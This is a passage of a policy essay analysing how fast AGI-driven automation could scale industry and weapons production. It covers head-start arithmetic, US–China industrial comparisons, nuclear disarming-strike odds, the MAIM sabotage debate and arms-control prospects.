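An imaginary economy with only one product, machines, shows how the last step works. Suppose that making $100 worth of machines a year takes $80 worth of machines. Of the $100, $45 goes on materials and parts and $8 on replacing machines that wear out. The remaining $47 is new machines. The growth rate is then

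g = 47 / 80 ≈ 0.59 a year

and the doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 1.2 years. Binder does the same for hundreds of industries at once, so that each makes enough for all the others. He gives the full method in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses a slightly different division into 398 industries.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run as many hours as now | 1.2 years |
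| Factories run day and night | 11 months |
| Day and night, but robots and computing cost ten times as much | 1.5 years |
| Day and night, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, but people consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The result changes little even if robots cost ten times as much, because robots are a small part of the equipment that an industrial economy needs. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if factories changed their methods to suit robots. That estimate depends on more guesses, so yearly doubling is a better figure to test.

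### Why the first doubling takes years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The many houses, shops and hospitals in the United States are of little use for making machine tools.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take if living standards did not fall. Binder uses electricity as a rough measure of the whole economy, since every industry needs it. If people reinvested half of all output and new equipment took six months to come into use, electricity output would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Even if factories ran day and night and new equipment worked immediately, the first doubling would take 2.4 years.

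These times are counted from full automation, not from the day someone builds an AGI. They also depend on factories working when they open, so a state that built several plants like the one in Mesquite would take longer.

However, a government at war can make many more weapons without doubling the whole economy. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Weapons are also a tiny part of industry. Two thousand PAC-3 interceptors a year, at about $4 million each, would cost $8 billion, or around 0.3% of what US manufacturing adds to the economy. A state could make ten times as many with hardly any growth in the rest of industry, provided it built the special plants for motors and seekers.

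Production time also depends on how many weapons are needed. An attack on 100 launchers with two missiles each would take 200 missiles, which is more than 28 years of production at Dark Eagle's rate of seven a year but four months at the PAC-3's present rate. A leader that needed only a few hundred of a new missile might have them soon after opening one good factory, while a force large enough to fight a long war would need a much bigger industry.

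Weapons production also competes with economic growth, because a machine tool that is making missile parts can't be making more machine tools. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. A leader that concentrated on growth would have few new weapons in the first years, so one that feared an early war would have to accept slower growth.

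### The value of a head start

Suppose two states have industries of the same size, and output doubles every d years once automation begins. After t years, the leader's output is 2^(t/d) times its starting level. If the rival begins L years later, its output at that moment is 2^((t−L)/d) times the same starting level. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

2^(t/d) / 2^((t−L)/d) = 2^(L/d)

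| Head start | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |

In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year head start gives four times the rival's output. That could win a long war between states with similar weapons. A six-month lead gives only 1.4 times the output, which a better-prepared defender could easily withstand.

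The last column matters most early on, because the first doubling takes about four years. In that period, even a two-year lead in automation would give the leader only about 1.4 times its rival's total output. The leader's advantage in machinery and metals could be larger.

The formula also assumes that the rival reinvests as much as the leader. Suppose the leader reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, while a frightened rival reinvests everything and doubles every year. With a two-year head start, the leader has 2.3 times the rival's output when the rival begins, but the rival catches up three years later.

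It isn't clear how large an advantage in output would be decisive. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers why an economy twice the size of a rival's could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The Cold War is some evidence against this. The US economy was roughly twice the size of the Soviet one for much of that time, but the United States could not dictate terms to Moscow.

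### Can robots do the work yet?

All these growth rates depend on robots that can replace factory workers, and in 2026 nobody sells such a robot. Most industrial robots are still fixed arms that repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. They are precise and strong, but an engineer has to set them up for each new task.

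More general robots are improving. Binder reported in August 2026 that AI systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Those jobs are much easier than building a Stinger by hand, but he makes a good argument that the remaining problem is mainly control. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI with the same skill could too. Filling shells with explosive would be a natural early job for such robots, since accidents in that work kill people.

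The price of robots is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if it cost $150,000 and did half as much work, it would pay for itself in about 14 months.

The number of robots is a harder problem. In Binder's model, if factories run day and night, there are 20 million robots about four years after full automation. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made as of 2025. Going from 100,000 to 20 million in four years would mean doubling the total about every six months. Output of a new product sometimes grows that quickly from a small base, and not all the robots would have to be humanoids. But robot makers would need the supply of motors, gears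 and bearings to grow just as fast, and they would compete with weapons factories for machine tools.

Chips might also run short. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the most advanced chips are extremely complicated to make and need equipment with long delivery times, so production might not double every year however much people spent. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the total equipment and doubted they would be the bottleneck, but he admitted he had not studied them in detail.

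### What if some tasks still need people?

Economists agree more than it seems about full automation, and their main disagreement is about partial automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, even without faster research.

The economists Jones and Tonetti stress "weak links", tasks that still need people and hold back everything else. In their model, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060. They warn that the paper is very preliminary and that they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. They also assume gradual automation rather than the sudden arrival of AGI, so their numbers do not contradict Binder's.

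In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder says that people freed from automated work can do whatever tasks remain. If one task in 20 still needs a person, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs out of workers. That is right for an economy with time to retrain people, but less convincing for a missile factory in its first year. When the Stinger line restarted, the country had millions of workers but very few who could assemble the missile. An AI instructor could train new assemblers faster, but they would still need to practise on real parts and have their work inspected.

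### If China has the factories

The country that leads in AI may not lead in manufacturing. The United States has most of the best AI models, but China has more of nearly everything used in heavy industry. The 2024 figures below, some of them approximate, come from the World Bank and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (manufacturing value), Ember (electricity), the World Steel Association (steel), and the International Federation of Robotics (robots).

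| 2024 | China | United States | China's advantage | Head start that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by manufacturing | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 times | 8 months |
| Electricity generated | 10,100 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 2.3 times | 1 year 2 months |
| Industrial robots installed that year | 295,000 | 34,000 | 9 times | 3 years 1 month |
| Crude steel | 1,005 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | 13 times | 3 years 8 months |

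The last column comes from rearranging the head-start formula. If China starts with k times the United States' output and both economies double every year, the United States needs a head start of log₂(k) years to match China's output.

Comparing steel output exaggerates China's advantage, because much of the steel goes into buildings and a missile uses very little. Manufacturing value added is probably the fairest single measure, though it includes food and medicines. The United States could also use factories in Japan, South Korea and Germany, if those countries were willing to share the risk of a war. Making many robots doesn't guarantee that a country can make good rocket motors or seekers, which US companies have long experience making.

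Even so, a six-month lead in automation with yearly doubling would give the United States a 1.4-fold gain, less than China's present advantage by value. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but he expects China's economy to double somewhat sooner than the American one because it uses more labour and less equipment. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Such a state could order people to consume less and override planning disputes to build factories, which would help most in the first few years.

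China would still need comparable AI to run its robots, and might get that AI late or not at all. If China were two years behind and output doubled every year, the United States would overtake it in value of output and electricity, though not in robots or steel. But if the first doubling took four years, a two-year lead would increase total US output only 1.4 times, and China would still have the larger industry when its own automation began.

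## What rivals can do while the weapons are being built

A rival with a large industry benefits from the leader's long building time only if it uses the time well. Suppose the leading state takes T years to field a weapon. A rival gets equally good AI L years after the leader, and then takes T′ years to field the same weapon. The leader has the weapon from year T and the rival has it from year L + T′, so the leader's advantage lasts for

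W = L + T′ − T

If the lead L is one year and both states take five years to build the weapon, only the leader has it from year five to year six. As in the earlier example of a nine-month lead, a delay that both sides share postpones the advantage without shrinking it.

The rival may be able to defend itself without copying the weapon. Suppose it can have a countermeasure ready two years after it first sees the weapon. The advantage then ends as soon as either the countermeasure or the copy is ready. In the table, the rival is always one year behind in AI.

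| Time each state takes to field the weapon | When the rival first sees it | Countermeasure ready | Copy ready | Advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Flight tests in year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | No time at all |
| 5 years | Combat in year 5 | Year 7 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| 2 years | Flight tests in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3 | 1 year |

A long building time therefore helps the rival mainly by giving it warning. In the top row, the rival sees the missile two years before the leader can use it and has a defence ready just in time. In the bottom row, AI has shortened the whole programme, so the rival gets only one year's notice. Rivals are most likely to be able to use the time when a programme is slow and the leader cannot hide it, but the warning does not help if they have no countermeasure to build.

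### Copying the weapon

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Soviet spies had sent home a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists largely copied it. But they still needed uranium mines and a reactor to make the plutonium, and getting these took much of the four years.

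AI would make stolen designs less valuable compared with stolen test results. Design took four of the imaginary missile's 12 years, so stolen drawings might save a rival with ordinary engineers up to four years. If the rival's AI can design ten times faster, the drawings save at most five months. Prototypes and testing still take five years, so the rival would gain far more from the leader's flight data and lists of faults, which would let it skip the versions that failed.

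Some rivals may prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, describes a "fast follower" strategy for China in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. China's leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could, and expect to put the technology to better use. In the formula, they would accept a larger L in return for a smaller T′. If China were a year behind in AI but took four years to field a missile that took the United States five, the American advantage would disappear. Mueller adds that China would then have little reason to attack American AI laboratories, since it would be relying on their work.

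### Finding a countermeasure

In November 1939, German aircraft dropped a new kind of mine off the British coast. One landed on a mudflat, where naval experts took it apart and found that a passing ship's magnetism set it off. Within months, Britain was fitting ships with electric cables that cancelled their magnetism. British engineers could counter the mine without building one of their own, and the cables were much simpler than the weapon.

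Weisiger expects similar responses to weapons that use AGI, because whatever gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. He also says that opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. When Germany attacked France through the Ardennes in 1940, the French and British could have cut off the German army if they had recognised the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

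Weisiger expects AI-directed forces to need constant resupply. This would favour the side with more factories, which may not be the side with the better AI. He concludes that AGI would give its first user a real but limited advantage over another advanced military, and a much larger one over a backward military.

His evidence comes from wars in which both sides invented at roughly human speed. Suppose the leader changes its drones every three months and the rival needs six months to answer each change. The rival would always defend against a drone that the leader had already replaced. This would not happen if the leader's factories also needed six months to switch designs, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly each side can change its production lines.

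In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare in case a rival gets ahead. They recommend making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. These preparations cost money in advance but would be useful whoever reached AGI first.

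### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

A rival that already has nuclear weapons may not need to match the leader's new ones. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to change this. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is still quite safe from invasion, because an invader would risk losing cities. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it.

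To escape this risk, the leader would need either a strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such an attack. Suppose there are 5,000, all of them necessary, and each works 99.99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that they all work is

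0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Backup weapons would improve these odds, though one wrong assumption about where submarines hide could make many backups fail at once. But Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know the odds. The attack would happen only once, and the leader could not rehearse it against the real target or check whether a simulation of it was accurate. The leader would also have to wonder whether the rival had hacked its systems.

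Fearon adds that ideas for new weapons still need factories and organisations. Even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people with conflicting interests and incomplete information would have to make thousands of decisions about producing and using them. Fully automated factories would remove only some of this friction.

Pimpale makes the best case for the other side. He thinks a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends on weapons. During the Cold War, stopping a missile cost far more than building one, so a state could defeat a missile defence by adding missiles. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs by the mid-2030s while its rival's costs stay the same, which could reverse the ratio.

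The table sets his proposals beside possible replies, most of them from Fearon.

| The rival's weapon | How the leader might defeat it | How the rival might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, underwater drones to follow them | Decoys, or patrols in large inland lakes |
| Mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Decoys and more launchers |
| Missiles in silos | Very accurate missiles that arrive within about ten minutes | More silos, or a policy of launching on warning |
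| Missiles that survive the strike | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Decoys, hypersonic gliders, nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs |

Some countermeasures already exist. Fearon notes that American missile defences seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead very long distances. Interceptors in orbit could not stop it.

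Pimpale's own example also depends on a bigger saving than he forecasts. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. With only the two- or threefold saving from free office work, the interceptor would still cost three to five times as much as the missile. The prices are only illustrations, but if interceptors start out much more expensive than missiles, they would take much longer to become cheaper than them.

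Even a good ratio might not be enough, because a rival can deter an attack with very few surviving warheads. Suppose it has 600, about as many as analysts estimated China had in 2025. If a first strike destroys 97% of them, 18 are left. If the leader's defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that it stops all 18 is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If the rival had doubled its arsenal beforehand, 36 would be left and the chance would fall to 2%. For a 90% chance of losing no city, the leader's first strike would have to destroy all but one of the original 600.

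Fearon therefore has the better argument about whether a sensible leader would try a disarming strike, but Pimpale is more convincing about what might happen before anyone could attempt one. He expects nuclear powers that feared such a strike to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide whether to retaliate, and target each other's satellites and chip industries. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if the interceptors never worked.

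He also thinks a leader able to disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power without actually disarming them. Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would allow much coercion on vital matters. In his view, a crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state defending its survival will usually bid higher than one seeking a concession. The leader might still win disputes over territory that mattered less to the rival.

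### When the defender's hardware is the slow part

Slow construction can also hurt the state that is trying to protect its nuclear weapons. In a scenario from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, scientists would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned new missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science of finding it would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of its service life.

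The attacker would also have to build new equipment, such as sensors to find submarines. One possible sensor uses superconductors to detect the tiny magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull, and it would be far more practical with materials that work at higher temperatures. AI is helping researchers look for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. After a breakthrough, a navy would still need large numbers of sensors across the oceans. However, it might make thousands of small sensors in a few years, while a submarine takes years to build and then serves for decades.

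Instead of replacing its submarines, a defender could buy mobile launchers or decoys, which take much less time to build. According to Pimpale, China and Russia already have mobile land-based launchers, but the United States, Britain and France do not. Better detection would threaten Britain most, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The time needed to build new weapons protects a state only if the attacker's slowest step takes longer than the defender's.

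### Sabotaging the leader

A rival that expects to lose the race could try to slow the leader down. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to controlling a superintelligence, using methods that could range from secretly spoiling the training of an AI model to bombing data centres. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They hoped that fear of sabotage would deter every state from trying to dominate the others, much as fear of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

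Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out several objections to MAIM that he and two RAND colleagues have made. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies would struggle to tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could get away with striking first, while MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so.

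AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that building superintelligence would create these tensions and give states a strong reason to threaten sabotage, with or without a doctrine. This answers the complaint that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make the threats more credible or give states a clear moment to act.

Covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing, because a large missile attack on a nuclear power would be obvious and could lead to nuclear war. In his chapter on averting such attacks, Mueller points out that small, deniable attacks are much harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. They would usually do less damage, but a rival might not need to do much. If sabotage at a propellant plant meant the leader took six years to field its weapons instead of five, it would erase the one-year advantage in the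 earlier example.

### Does visible construction calm rivals or alarm them?

Sabotage is less urgent if superintelligence cannot quickly produce new weapons. Mazarr expects many of superintelligence's benefits to take years to appear, because scientists have to confirm discoveries and manufacturers have to make the goods. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race between the United States and China in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had.

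Rivals can also get evidence from the building work, because the leader would have to build factories and launch missiles, which satellites can often see. This evidence would be useful if the research itself stayed secret. Pruet and colleagues worry that scientists might make important military discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders noticing.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on this kind of warning. It limited American and Soviet missile defences and restricted where each country could put large radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide. In 1983, US satellites found a forbidden radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States complained for years without attacking it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the unfinished radar.

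Israel watched Iraq build the Osirak nuclear reactor and bombed it in June 1981. It wanted to act before the reactor was running, because a later strike could have spread radioactive material. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons work in secret.

A rival's reaction probably depends on whether it has another way to protect itself. The United States had a large nuclear force and could have built more missiles long before one radar made a difference. Israel, however, saw no safe way to live with an Iraqi bomb. A state that needs two years to build a countermeasure can wait if the leader's weapon is four years away. If the weapon is six months away, attacking the factory becomes more tempting. The leader could reduce that temptation by giving its rivals more time, though it would lose some of its advantage.

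Mistaken beliefs can be as dangerous as real weapons. Mueller mentions Japan's leaders, who began a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AGI race completely might feel the same, even if American factories were years from producing anything decisive. He also notes that the country in the lead might attack first to stay ahead.

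### Negotiating limits

A rival could also try to negotiate a treaty. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. But he doubts the leader would sign a treaty that mainly helped its rival, because arms control has worked when both sides had something to lose.

Another difficulty, which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise in Kreps and colleagues, is that military and civilian AI are often the same, so checking an agreement on AI would mean inspecting a country's military and economic secrets. Weapons are easier to check, because inspectors can count launchers without reading any software, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be impossible to hide. The slow physical stages of building and testing weapons could therefore be better subjects for a treaty than AI itself.

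The leader might have more reason to sign than Pimpale suggests. A rival that feared losing its deterrent might keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which would put the leader's cities at risk of a mistaken launch. The leader would also want to protect its laboratories from sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each make its own programmes harder to damage in case the other breaks the promise. Such promises would be easier to believe if the leader also delayed the weapons that worried its rival most.

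### What a lead of several years is worth

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground campaign lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition lost very few tanks while Iraq lost thousands.

The coalition's lead, however, was in weapons its forces already had and knew how to use. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, had been in service since 1983. The United States also had more than five months to move its forces to the Gulf before the war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that superior technology was so devastating partly because it punished Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A state with a thirty-year lead only in weapon designs stored on its computers would have none of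 the coalition's advantages.

Kokotajlo's earlier estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough has the same problem. If weapons take five years to field, neither side will have any weapons based on the new ideas in service for the first five years.

After that, the leader's position improves. The formula describes the advantage from one weapon, but a leader would keep inventing new ones. If it fields a new generation of missiles every year and its rival is always a year behind, each generation opens another one-year window. If AI had made research 30 times faster, the leader's missiles might by year six be decades ahead of its rival's, measured at the old pace of research. The shared delay would have given the rival five years to prepare but would not have closed the gap.

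The leader can keep fielding newer weapons than its rival only if it stays a year ahead in AI and can build each generation as quickly as it invents it. A factory that needs three years to change products would never build most of the new designs. The leader's advantage also depends on the rival copying each weapon in turn, when the rival might do better to find a cheap defence that works against several generations.

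### Growing past rivals without a war

The leader might also become dominant by growing much faster than everyone else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines how this could happen without aggression. If robots and AI can do all the work, a larger economy can build more workers and make more discoveries, so growth might speed up as the economy gets bigger. His simplified formula for output after t years is

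Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05. The larger one first grows at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%. After eight years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so a twofold advantage has become sixfold. With the steady doubling assumed earlier, the ratio would have stayed at two. The larger country's output in this formula becomes infinite after ten years, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

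Countries that trade can grow together, so if the United States stayed at about a quarter of world output, the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. To avoid this, Davidson thinks a country or alliance would need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

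Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German workers might follow an American AI's instructions to make robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have the robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The leader's own companies would lose a great deal of business as a result.

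Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same problem with two competing economies. In the simplest version, both have enough hardware and can invest quickly. Left alone, the leader's technology advantage fades at a rate a, and its advantage in putting AI to use fades at a rate b. However, using AI widely helps to improve it, with a strength β, and better AI encourages wider use, with a strength ρ. The lead grows if

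βρ > ab

Suppose both advantages fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ab, and the rival catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than ab, and the lead grows even though technology still spreads to the rival.

In this model, a hardware shortage does not necessarily help the rival. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to improve its AI, and then earn still more, while the rival earns too little to buy the hardware it needs to keep up. This is a strong reason to doubt that physical bottlenecks protect those who are behind.

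The rival caught up in only about a fifth of Sytsma's simulations. That share depends heavily on a parameter nobody has measured for AGI, so it is not a forecast. The parameter determines whether a technology lead shrinks or grows over time. Sytsma drew its value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws were positive, and a positive value makes a lead grow almost regardless of the other assumptions. The value was positive in 96% of the simulations in which the leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years.

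In those self-reinforcing cases, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. Rivals would have time to act, and Sytsma finds they would do better to act while the gap was small. RAND also suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it coped better with the accidents and disruption AI caused.

With an enormous economy, the leader could buy almost anything for sale and outspend every rival on weapons. It could probably also make poorer states depend on its technology. But if Fearon is right, it still couldn't invade a country like North Korea without risking its own cities.
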